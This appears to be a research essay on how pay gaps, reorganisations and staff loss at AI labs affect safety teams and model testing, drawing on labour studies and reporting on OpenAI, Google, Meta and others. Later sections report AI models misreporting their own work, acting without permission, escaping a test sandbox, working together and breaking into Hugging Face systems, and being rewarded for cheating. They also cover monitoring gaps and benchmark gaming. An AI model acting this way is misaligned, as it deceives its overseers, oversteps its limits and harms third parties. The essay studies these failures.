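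Employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of a fifth. Those who earned more than the median were no happier than before. The lower-paid staff seem to have taken the news as an insult rather than as a welcome sign of how much they might earn one day. Their pay rank in the department mattered more than the size of the gap in dollars.

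The averages include many people who ignored the email, so the effect on those who looked up salaries because of it could have been three or four times as large. The evidence on quitting is weaker. Two to three years later, turnover among the lowest-paid quarter was 2.3 percentage points higher for those who had received the email, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. California was also in a deep recession for much of that time, so unhappy staff had few other jobs to go to. Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, which could have skewed the results. However, a placebo email about administrators' pay discouraged about as many people from replying and did not reduce satisfaction.

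*The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani, 2018) measured what workers did rather than what they said. The researchers employed 378 people in Odisha, India, for a month to make products such as rope, brooms and incense sticks. The workers sat in groups of three. In some groups everyone earned the same daily wage, and in others more productive workers earned more, with steps of less than 5% between wages. The wage also varied across the equal-pay groups, so the researchers could compare people who earned the same amount but whose colleagues earned either more or the same.

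When workers could not easily see who produced more, unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points, even though workers lost a day's wage for each day they missed. When workers could see that their better-paid colleagues produced more, unequal pay had no detectable effect. Groups with unequal pay also cooperated badly, according to Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani's 2016 working paper. When asked on the last day to build a tower together for a shared reward, they built towers 17% shorter than the other groups.

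Card and colleagues found no effect on better-paid workers, but in Odisha even the best-paid member of an unequal group came to work less often. This may be because the Indian workers spent every day for a month beside people who resented them, whereas the Californians had only looked at a website. Breza and colleagues also ruled out later raises. In an ordinary job, the chance of a raise might make unequal pay easier to accept.

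AI companies probably resemble the groups whose output was hard to see, because hundreds of people may contribute to a model and outsiders to a team can rarely tell whose idea improved it. But people mostly compare themselves with those close by. In Odisha, 87% of workers knew what both members of their own group earned, although managers kept wages secret, and they knew the wages of other groups only 7% of the time. A Llama engineer might therefore have cared more about a slightly better-paid teammate than about a millionaire in TBD Lab if newspapers hadn't reported roughly what people there earned.

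### What a star takes along

Companies that pay these sums assume that an outstanding researcher will be just as good elsewhere. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda tested this assumption on star share analysts in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008). Analysts suit this test because much of their work looks individual and outsiders can judge it. An earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda used data on investment banks from 1988 to 1996.

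When stars changed employer, their performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The fall was worst for those who moved alone or went to a weaker firm. But stars who moved between firms of similar quality recovered after two years, and those who went to a better firm or brought teammates with them had no significant decline. Some of their skill evidently depended on particular colleagues and on the firm.

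Firms tend to recruit people after an exceptionally good year, and most people do worse after such a year wherever they work, which may explain part of the decline. It doesn't easily explain why analysts who brought colleagues did better, but the most capable analysts might also be the ones colleagues are willing to follow.

These findings seem to favour buying whole teams, but Kim found that acquired teams tend to leave. The later version of Kim's research, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (2024), found a smaller gap in turnover between acquired and ordinary staff when employees had worked together longer, when the founders stayed, and when the buyer kept the acquired company separate. This suggests that a buyer might keep both the people and their skills under these conditions.

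### Google's merger

Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014 and left it largely separate for nine years. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in California. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis took charge of the new unit, Google DeepMind, and Brain co-founder Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist.

The two labs had been rivals for years, most of their staff had no say in this merger, and Google had cut about 12,000 jobs across the company that January. The combined unit still released its first Gemini models that December and went on to build some of the best models in the world.

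Early success can't explain why the merger held together. In February 2024 Google had to stop Gemini from generating pictures of people after it produced historically absurd ones, and many users still preferred OpenAI's models. A lack of further reorganization can't explain it either, since Google moved more teams into the unit during 2024, including the one that built the Gemini app.

Leadership is a more plausible explanation. Staff at both labs could see one of their own founders in a senior position, and both founders, unlike Wang at Meta, had long research records. Google's arrangement also fits Kim's later results, since DeepMind had kept a founder and its staff had years to get used to Google's ownership before Google integrated the lab.

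The unit's goal was also easier to understand. ChatGPT had embarrassed Google, and the two labs had been splitting people and chips between competing large models. Merging the labs to build one family of models gave staff a reason for the disruption, even if they disliked it. But goals look clearer in hindsight, and if Gemini had failed, the same decision might now look like a panicked response to a competitor.

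None of this proves that morale at Google DeepMind was high. Business Insider reported in 2025 that the company had used non-compete agreements to keep some British staff from joining rivals for up to a year, while continuing to pay them. Such agreements can deter people who want to leave. Google also reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal with the start-up Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, a prominent former Brain researcher.

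### Apple's lost researchers

Apple lost many of the people who built its AI models, though it had no AI layoffs on the scale of Meta's. In June 2024 it advertised a version of its voice assistant, Siri, that would understand a user's personal information and act across apps. In March 2025 it postponed these features. It then moved responsibility for Siri from its head of AI, John Giannandrea, to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset.

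That summer Bloomberg reported that Apple was considering using another company's models to run Siri, and that this had discouraged the team building Apple's own. Pang, who led the team, left for Meta in July 2025, and several colleagues also left Apple over the next few months. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini.

One explanation for the departures is that Apple's researchers no longer knew whether the company wanted what they were building. Another is that Meta was offering enormous sums. Pang's package was reportedly worth more than $200 million over several years, which might have tempted even someone who was happy at Apple. The doubts about the team's future and Meta's offers arrived within weeks of each other, so the timing of the departures can't show which one led people to leave.

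Comparing the three companies adds a little more evidence. Pay alone isn't enough to keep people, since Pang soon left Meta too. Apple's exodus happened without large layoffs, so those aren't necessary for one. Google had better leadership and a clearer goal than the other two, but it also had better results, and three companies are too few to say which mattered most.

### Whether AI researchers react the same way

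AI researchers have more outside offers than almost anyone in these studies. Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024 for Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. He returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and joined Meta that August. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) described him as the latest leading researcher to have moved among several rival labs. An unhappy researcher with such options can leave within days, while an unhappy administrator in California in 2009 might have had to stay. Card and colleagues' weak result on turnover may therefore understate how much a pay gap would increase turnover in an AI lab.

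However, moves like Metz's make the news because the people are famous. The press doesn't cover an engineer who stays on the same team for five years, and a less well-known researcher may have no rival bidding for them. These stories are therefore a poor guide to how easily the other few thousand people in a large AI unit could leave.

Very high pay could make people either more or less likely to quit. Shares that vest gradually give them a reason to wait, much as Kim suspected of his high earners. But someone who has already made $20 million can afford to quit over a disagreement that someone who needs the salary would tolerate. Such people probably also care less about the threat of layoffs and more about losing interesting work.

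None of these studies measured devotion to a mission, which is probably their biggest gap when applied to AI labs. People who believe their work is important may tolerate lower pay or a bad manager for years, then leave quickly if the company changes direction. In that case, the evidence on lack of choice would apply to AI labs better than the evidence on pay. This might be especially true of safety researchers, because many chose the work out of worry about what AI could do. They could see a transfer to product work as the end of their reason for being there.

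AI teams are also small enough that the average effects are hard to spot. If a lab of 100 people normally loses about ten a year, a round of layoffs with the effect that Trevor and Nyberg found would raise that by two or three. Chance alone often changes the total by three, so even with an accurate count of departures after one reorganisation, an observer could easily miss a real effect or see one that isn't there.

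## What happens when safety teams are merged, moved or closed

OpenAI's history provides the best available evidence of how safety researchers react when they lose their team. Between 2024 and 2026 the company closed three teams that worked on long-term AI risks, then put its remaining safety teams under a research executive. It generally moved the affected staff to other teams instead of dismissing them, so fear of unemployment probably explains few of the departures.

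### Superalignment and its missing chips

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a researcher in alignment (making models do what people want). OpenAI gave them four years to solve the problem and promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

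Two other groups handled nearer-term problems. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, and Preparedness assessed the dangers of each new model. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023) cites a report that the three groups replaced a single division, whose head had stepped down that July.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. Sutskever, by contrast, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. The company moved the team's work into its wider research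 and created a board committee on safety and security.

Leike also complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. According to Tech Brew's summary, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. That is at least nine-tenths less than the promised 20%. But OpenAI had promised the computing over four years. If it meant a fixed amount to be used at an even pace, the team was due only about 4% in its ten months, and the shortfall was still between a half and three-quarters.

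Many of its researchers left too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). The estimate comes from one critic and excludes people who worked on the safety of current models. Kokotajlo also said some members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could do similar work. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record.

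The closure can't explain all of these exits. Kokotajlo left before it, and had been thinking of leaving before November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him within days. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to the office. The team may have closed partly because its leaders had already lost a fight over the company's direction.

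### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after six years. His team had studied how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for very capable AI. In a farewell message published by Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, Brundage said the team's economic researchers would join OpenAI's new chief economist and the other staff would move to other parts of the company. Some projects would pass to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was building.

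Brundage was much less critical than Leike. He wanted to work on problems that affected the whole industry and thought he could do more good from outside it. He accepted that a company could reasonably restrict what its staff published, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". OpenAI offered to support his later work. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

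Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team a month earlier to promote the company's stated aim that AGI should benefit everyone. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the moves. Achiam told colleagues in July that he was leaving.

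Mission Alignment was more closely linked to AGI Readiness than to Superalignment, which Gizmodo described as its apparent predecessor. It was a poor substitute for Superalignment because it had seven people and a remit to promote the company's mission, while Superalignment was a research group with a claim on a fifth of the company's chips. Any AGI Readiness project that Brundage handed to Achiam in October 2024 needed another new team 16 months later, if anyone was still working on it.

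### The merger of July 2026

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI's safety staff reported to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to The Information, as cited in Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026). In July, Chen added a layer of management between himself and the safety teams, telling staff in a memo that the teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety.

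Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, told staff the same week that he was leaving. His work had included evaluating dangerous capabilities (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. Zeff, who obtained the memo for Wired, gave no reason for the departure, so it's unclear whether Heidecke objected to the merger.

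Chen argued that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that the change would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. This is a reasonable argument for putting safety staff closer to the researchers, but the faster schedule he described also leaves those staff less time for each model. Gizmodo thought the young industry might simply still be working out where safety checks belong, and found no direct evidence that OpenAI was clearing the way for faster launches.

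Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, also left that summer. Bakalar had been there for less than a year. In early 2025 Agarwal chaired the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that recommends safeguards, but the chair rotates every year, so she may have handed it over long before she left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the company's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. One of Axios's sources called the recent departures an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders, but the article was mainly about business executives, so the source may not have meant the safety staff.

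### What goes missing in a move

A safety team with its own budget has someone whose job is to demand it. OpenAI had publicly promised chips to Leike's Superalignment team, so he could complain when the team lacked them. A researcher who moves from such a team into a general research group has to compete for chips with colleagues whose work will improve the next product. The move also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the company is giving safety work the chips it promised.

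A reorganization can also cut off a safety team's access to senior management. Sutskever, the chief scientist, co-led Superalignment, and Brundage described executives and the board as the audience for his advice. According to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Jain reported to Glaese after the July merger, and Glaese reports to Chen. Each additional manager can delay a warning or tone it down. But access does not guarantee influence, since Sutskever's rank did not get his team its computing power.

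The loss of a named owner may be the most dangerous effect of a reorganization, because a task can then lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of Preparedness, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down within a year to become what he called an "intern" on a healthcare project. OpenAI then spread the preparedness work over several teams and put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* in the newsletter Obsolete. An anonymous former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were so siloed that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

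A reorganisation can also make it clearer who is responsible for safety work. In August 2026, when OpenAI denied a report that it had disbanded the Preparedness team, a spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. OpenAI had not previously named the executive responsible for this work, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

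The company can also lose people who joined for a particular mission. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who had worked with Brundage, left about a month after he did. She told colleagues that she could pursue the AGI Readiness team's goals better elsewhere now that the team was gone. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* found that safety staff who resigned from OpenAI often mentioned changes in its culture and too little investment in safety. These reasons come from people who chose to explain their departures in public. Those who moved to another team and stayed have said much less, and some of them may have been content.

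### Separate or embedded?

People who favour a separate safety team argue that nobody should have to tell their own manager that the manager's launch must wait. A separate team can also compare risks across projects, and outsiders know whom to blame if it misses something. The usual reply is that engineers can easily ignore such a team and may never use its assessments, however careful they are.

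Embedded safety staff can fix a problem while the model is still in training, and their colleagues are more likely to trust them if they understand the work. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the company's 2026 changes on these grounds, promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

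OpenAI's record strongly supports the claim that companies can ignore separate safety teams. Its Superalignment team had its own leaders and a public promise of resources, but still did not get enough. However, the case is a poor test of whether a separate team can resist a launch, because Superalignment did long-term research and had no say over releases.

Preparedness is a better test, since it assessed models before release. The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* reported that staff complained in 2024, when Preparedness was still a separate team, that OpenAI had planned a launch before it knew the safety test results. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If that is right, the team's authority depended on who led it, and being a separate team did little to protect that authority.

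The case for embedded teams looks stronger after the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra over the "Critical" hacking threshold. It released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly strengthened. Later that month it cancelled the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

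Jain told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI cancelled the release because the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, and that major developers rarely drop a release for such reasons. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

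So safety staff who report to a research executive can evidently help stop a launch. In August, TNW had suggested judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announced its next pause itself or someone else discovered it. OpenAI did fairly well by that standard, because its head of safety gave the reasons on the record.

But this was probably an easier case than it looks. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI expected to have more capable models soon. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public after a summer of embarrassing security incidents. It isn't publicly known who made the decision, and a separate team might have made the same one. A harder test would be a model that customers would love but only the safety staff wanted to hold back.

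The other half of the argument, that embedded staff give way to their managers' deadlines, is still unproven at OpenAI. No public evidence shows Glaese or Chen overruling Jain, but this is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would learn of it only if someone inside talked. The older structure did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 in the week the merger became public, although the company acknowledged that the model showed worrying kinds of misaligned behaviour that earlier models had not.

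Written rules may matter more than either structure. The threshold that slowed Astra came from the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had since replaced the head of Preparedness more than once and reorganised the work around the framework, but the threshold still applied. Safety teams therefore have good reason to get their standards adopted as company policy while they have the influence. The protection is limited, though, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, and whoever is in charge now will decide what the new version requires.

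### Microsoft, xAI and Meta

Microsoft had a central Office of Responsible AI, which wrote principles and rules, and an ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply them. The ethics and society team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in a reorganisation in October 2022, mostly by transferring people, and eliminated it in March 2023 during company-wide layoffs, as Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer. In a recording of a meeting about the reorganisation, a Microsoft executive told the team that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

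Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and the central office. Former members of the team said that its closure left nobody to turn broad principles into designs. Microsoft had kept the central office and cut the people who worked most closely with designers, so working close to the product did not protect them from product pressure.

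The safety team at Elon Musk's xAI was reportedly small to begin with. CNN reported in January 2026 that three of its members had left in the weeks before users of the company's chatbot, Grok, began producing large numbers of sexualised images of real people. The next month a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. The failure is well documented, but there is much less evidence about its cause. Musk also wanted a chatbot with fewer restrictions, and a larger safety team might not have been able to change his mind.

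In June 2026 Meta hired three founders of Virtue AI, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and other members of its team to improve the security of Meta's AI agents. Virtue AI was a start-up that sold security tools to businesses, including automated red teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses, and guardrails that operate while the system is running. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) noted that the deal was for a group of people and not for a whole company. Neither side disclosed the terms. Meta and Virtue AI split in October, which was not the closure of a safety team, though it is easy to mistake for one.

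Meta split the three founders between two managers from the start. Li and Song reported to Nat Friedman, while Koyejo reported to the head of the research lab FAIR. Just over three months later, Meta said it was letting the Virtue AI hires go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesman who said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" and blamed clashing work styles. He added that the division was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

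Meta therefore lost specialists in securing AI agents soon after recruiting them, but it did not close an established group that decided whether its models were safe to release. The episode resembles the failed acquisitions in Kim's research more than the end of Superalignment, although here the buyer ended the relationship. Only Meta's explanation is public, and the clash of work styles it describes could mean anything from disagreements about meetings to disagreements about how much testing a product needs.

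### Where the researchers go

Some safety researchers who left OpenAI have stayed in the field. Leike joined Anthropic in the month he resigned and continued to lead alignment research there. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had been leading its alignment work, joined Anthropic in August 2024. Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence. Brundage founded a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. In the other direction, OpenAI recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness.

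Others had made similar moves years earlier. Beth Barnes, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded METR, which now tests models for several companies. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind before joining the UK's AI Security Institute. Their work may well have improved safety at more companies than it could have if they had stayed at one.

Some expertise does leave safety work. Schulman stayed at Anthropic for only about six months before joining Thinking Machines, a start-up whose main business is building AI. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor as head of Safety Systems, had already left OpenAI to help found it. Even a researcher who moves straight to another safety job loses the use of what they knew about OpenAI's models and about which colleagues would act on a warning. Groysberg's study of share analysts suggests that people who move with teammates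 lose less effectiveness. The same might be true of the researchers who joined former OpenAI colleagues at Anthropic, but nobody has measured it.

Whether these moves make AI safer overall depends on where the danger comes from. If the main need is better methods that every company can copy, it matters little who employs the researchers, and those with more freedom to publish may contribute more. If the main danger is a careless release by one company, moving safety staff from less careful labs to more careful ones makes things worse, even if the total number of safety researchers stays the same. The second possibility seems more worrying for the next few years, because outsiders can't test a model they don't know exists.

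Departures may also give the company a reason to listen to the staff who remain, because it fears losing them too. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios in August that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused some of its work. But Obsolete pointed out after Brundage's resignation that a public exit can also discourage other safety-minded people from joining. This matters mainly if OpenAI's leaders could have been persuaded, since each well-publicised resignation makes it harder to hire the people who might have persuaded them.

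## How staff loss and deadlines affect the testing of models

A safety team that has lost people will usually still deliver a report before the launch. The report may cover fewer tests, or the same tests done less carefully, and readers outside the company are unlikely to notice. Most of the evidence on how upheaval affects testing therefore comes from a few failures that became public and some releases that testing slowed or stopped.

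### Where a test can go wrong

Testers first choose which risks to look for. They then build a test, run it, interpret the results and report them, and someone has to act on the report. Losing experienced staff can do a lot of harm when testers are choosing the risks. A newcomer can work through a written list of dangers like Anthropic's, but someone who tested the last three models may remember odd behaviour that was never added to it.

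Well-staffed companies can also misjudge which activities to monitor. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on training runs and on employees' use of its models. It explained in August that it had considered these the riskiest activities. It did not monitor every evaluation, and its most serious known incident happened during unmonitored evaluations.

Building a new test can take months and produces nothing to show until the end, so it is easy to postpone. Staff with a deadline tend to reuse old tests instead. This makes it easier to compare a model with its predecessor, but the old test may be too easy for a newer model, or its answers may be in the model's training data.

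The harm from a short deadline is most obvious when staff run the tests. In 2024 OpenAI limited the safety testing of GPT-4o, then its newest model, to about a week to meet a May launch date, according to staff who spoke to The Washington Post. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process," which Futurism used as the title of an article. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

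The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days for work that had once taken months. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. If that is right, a team with one week would have missed them. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation saves time on tests that already exist, but it may help less with finding dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

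A shortened test can also lead to the same truthful report as a full one, that the model never succeeded at a dangerous task, but it provides weaker evidence. If a model fails all 50 attempts, its true success rate is probably below 6% (with 95% confidence). If the testers had time for only ten attempts, ten failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

When a model fails a test, somebody also has to work out whether it lacks the ability or the test software crashed, which often requires reading through what the model did. People in a hurry may check an alarming result more carefully than a reassuring one, because only the alarming one threatens the launch date.

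After testing a model, the company needs someone who can explain to executives and the public what the tests did and didn't cover. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He wrote that this made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Tenures are short partly because of turnover and partly because the company has hired quickly. As a result, most of the people who judge OpenAI's test results today can't have been there for many earlier models.

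The last step in testing, acting on the findings, depends more on authority than on skill. A tester may find a serious problem and describe it well, but nothing changes unless the finding reaches someone who can stop the work and thinks it is their job to do so. A reorganisation can easily leave it unclear whose job that is, even if every tester stays.

### A team of twelve that loses four

In a hypothetical example, twelve trained people have three months to test a model before its release, which gives them 36 person-months of work. Four of them leave on the first day, and the example optimistically assumes that the company replaces them immediately. The replacements' productivity rises steadily from zero to normal over six months, and two of the eight remaining members spend half their time training them throughout the three months. The team then does 24 person-months of work, a third less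 than planned.

Over the three months, the newcomers' productivity rises from 0% to 50% of normal, so it averages 25%. The team needs nine person-months to set up the tests and write the report, regardless of how many tests it runs, plus three person-months for each test.

| | Full team | After four leave |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff who only test | 12 × 3 = 36 | 6 × 3 = 18 |
| Trained staff who also teach | – | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |
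| Replacements | – | 4 × 0.75 = 3 |
| Total person-months | 36 | 24 |
| Set-up and report | 9 | 9 |
| Left for testing | 27 | 15 |
| Tests completed | 9 | 5 |

The team has lost a third of its trained people but can run 44% fewer tests, because the fixed work does not shrink. The replacements add three person-months before the release, but their two teachers lose the same amount of time training them, so there is no net gain. A manager who cared only about this launch would do better to wait until it was over before hiring anyone, although that would leave the team just as short for the next model.

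If the company moved the release date, the team could still run all nine tests. It would need about five and a half more weeks, since the newcomers would keep getting more useful. The departures therefore lead to four missing tests only because the company keeps the original date.

Real teams could do better or worse than this. If AI tools let everyone do 50% more work, the smaller team would get back to 36 person-months. But if the four who left included the only two people who understood biological weapons, extra effort from the cybersecurity testers would not replace their expertise. The team would probably keep the tests it already knew how to run and drop the new ones.

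### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, before a series of reorganisations that began in May. The company advertised a high score on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. An "experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, had ranked second there, just behind Google's best model.

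Meta gave the public a different version. Its small print described the leaderboard version as optimised for conversation, and that version's answers were longer and full of emojis. TechCrunch reported a week later that the public version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model it submitted was customised, and LMArena then tightened its rules.

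A much more serious accusation came from an anonymous forum post in Chinese, whose author claimed to have resigned from Meta. The author said that Meta's leaders had suggested mixing test questions into the model's training so that it would reach its targets by a deadline, which would be like letting a student memorise the exam paper. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, called the claim "simply not true". He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to early technical problems at the services running the model. No evidence has emerged to support the post, and outsiders never confirmed that its author worked at Meta.

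In January 2026, just after leaving Meta, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions of the model on different benchmarks to get better scores. LeCun had been a senior insider, but he ran a different research group and had by then fallen out with Meta's new AI leadership. His remarks support the complaint about special versions but not the claim about training on test questions, though many retellings treat the two as the same.

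*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4. Companies could withhold the scores they disliked. Even if users vote honestly, publishing only the best of many scores makes a model look better than it is. If 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each score by ten points, the best of them would be expected to score about 20 points too high.

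LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could test models privately. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, but their figure of 27 versions is a count rather than an opinion. Other large developers had also tested models privately, though fewer than Meta had.

The episode is good evidence that someone at Meta badly wanted an impressive leaderboard score at launch. The company's habit of measuring everyone's work, which Saxe described, would have given staff their own reasons to want one. The episode is much weaker evidence about safety testing, because LMArena measures whether people like a model's answers. A company could choose its best leaderboard score and still test carefully for dangerous abilities.

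It is also weak evidence about staff loss. Business Insider reported that by May 2025, only three of the 14 people who wrote the 2023 paper introducing Llama still worked at Meta. Newer staff may have lacked some of the skill of those who left, which could help explain why the model was disappointing. But choosing which version to submit did not require rare expertise, and those who chose presumably knew what they were doing.

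### Eight weeks of missed warnings at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident is a better guide to how pressure affects testing, because it happened during a safety evaluation. In July 2026, staff were testing OpenAI models for hacking ability when the models got out of their isolated environment, worked together without permission, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and others.

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say they were worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company introduced no extra security measures in response. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard carried its report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

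The models' behaviour then produced several warning signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent doing things that the test environment should have prevented, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about similar activity, but the on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In early July the activity caused an outage. The security team fixed the damage and the tests started again. The leaders who handled the outage did not realise how important the earlier warnings were.

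Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting, OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

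Different people at OpenAI therefore knew different parts of what was happening, and no one both knew all of it and had a clear duty to stop the tests. This is dysfunction in the strict sense, and the on-call staff on 27 June could have made the same wrong decision even if morale had been high.

OpenAI's own explanation is mostly technical. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, that 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test had never been solved by any of its models, and that the models rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses with customers. It already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models but had not turned this monitoring on for these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

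But OpenAI also admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed, and said it was still reviewing them. It did not blame a shortage of staff or a launch date. The evidence for deadline pressure comes from the two employees' emails and is fairly strong, because reporters read the replies. The evidence is weaker on what would have happened without that pressure. Executives might have agreed to more monitoring and still left out the evaluation that went wrong.

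*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Times report, includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. Employees said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the everyday security decisions, while Sam Altman was not deeply involved. So senior executives were responsible for security, and the confusion seems to have been lower down, among the people who saw each warning first.

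As remedies, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The most severe alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff would therefore need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas in June the on-call staff needed a reason to stop it. This change should make it much easier for a junior person to pause an evaluation.

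The rule still depends on having enough people who can judge an alert at any hour. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time staff. A team that has lost a third of its members could struggle to do this alongside its normal work.

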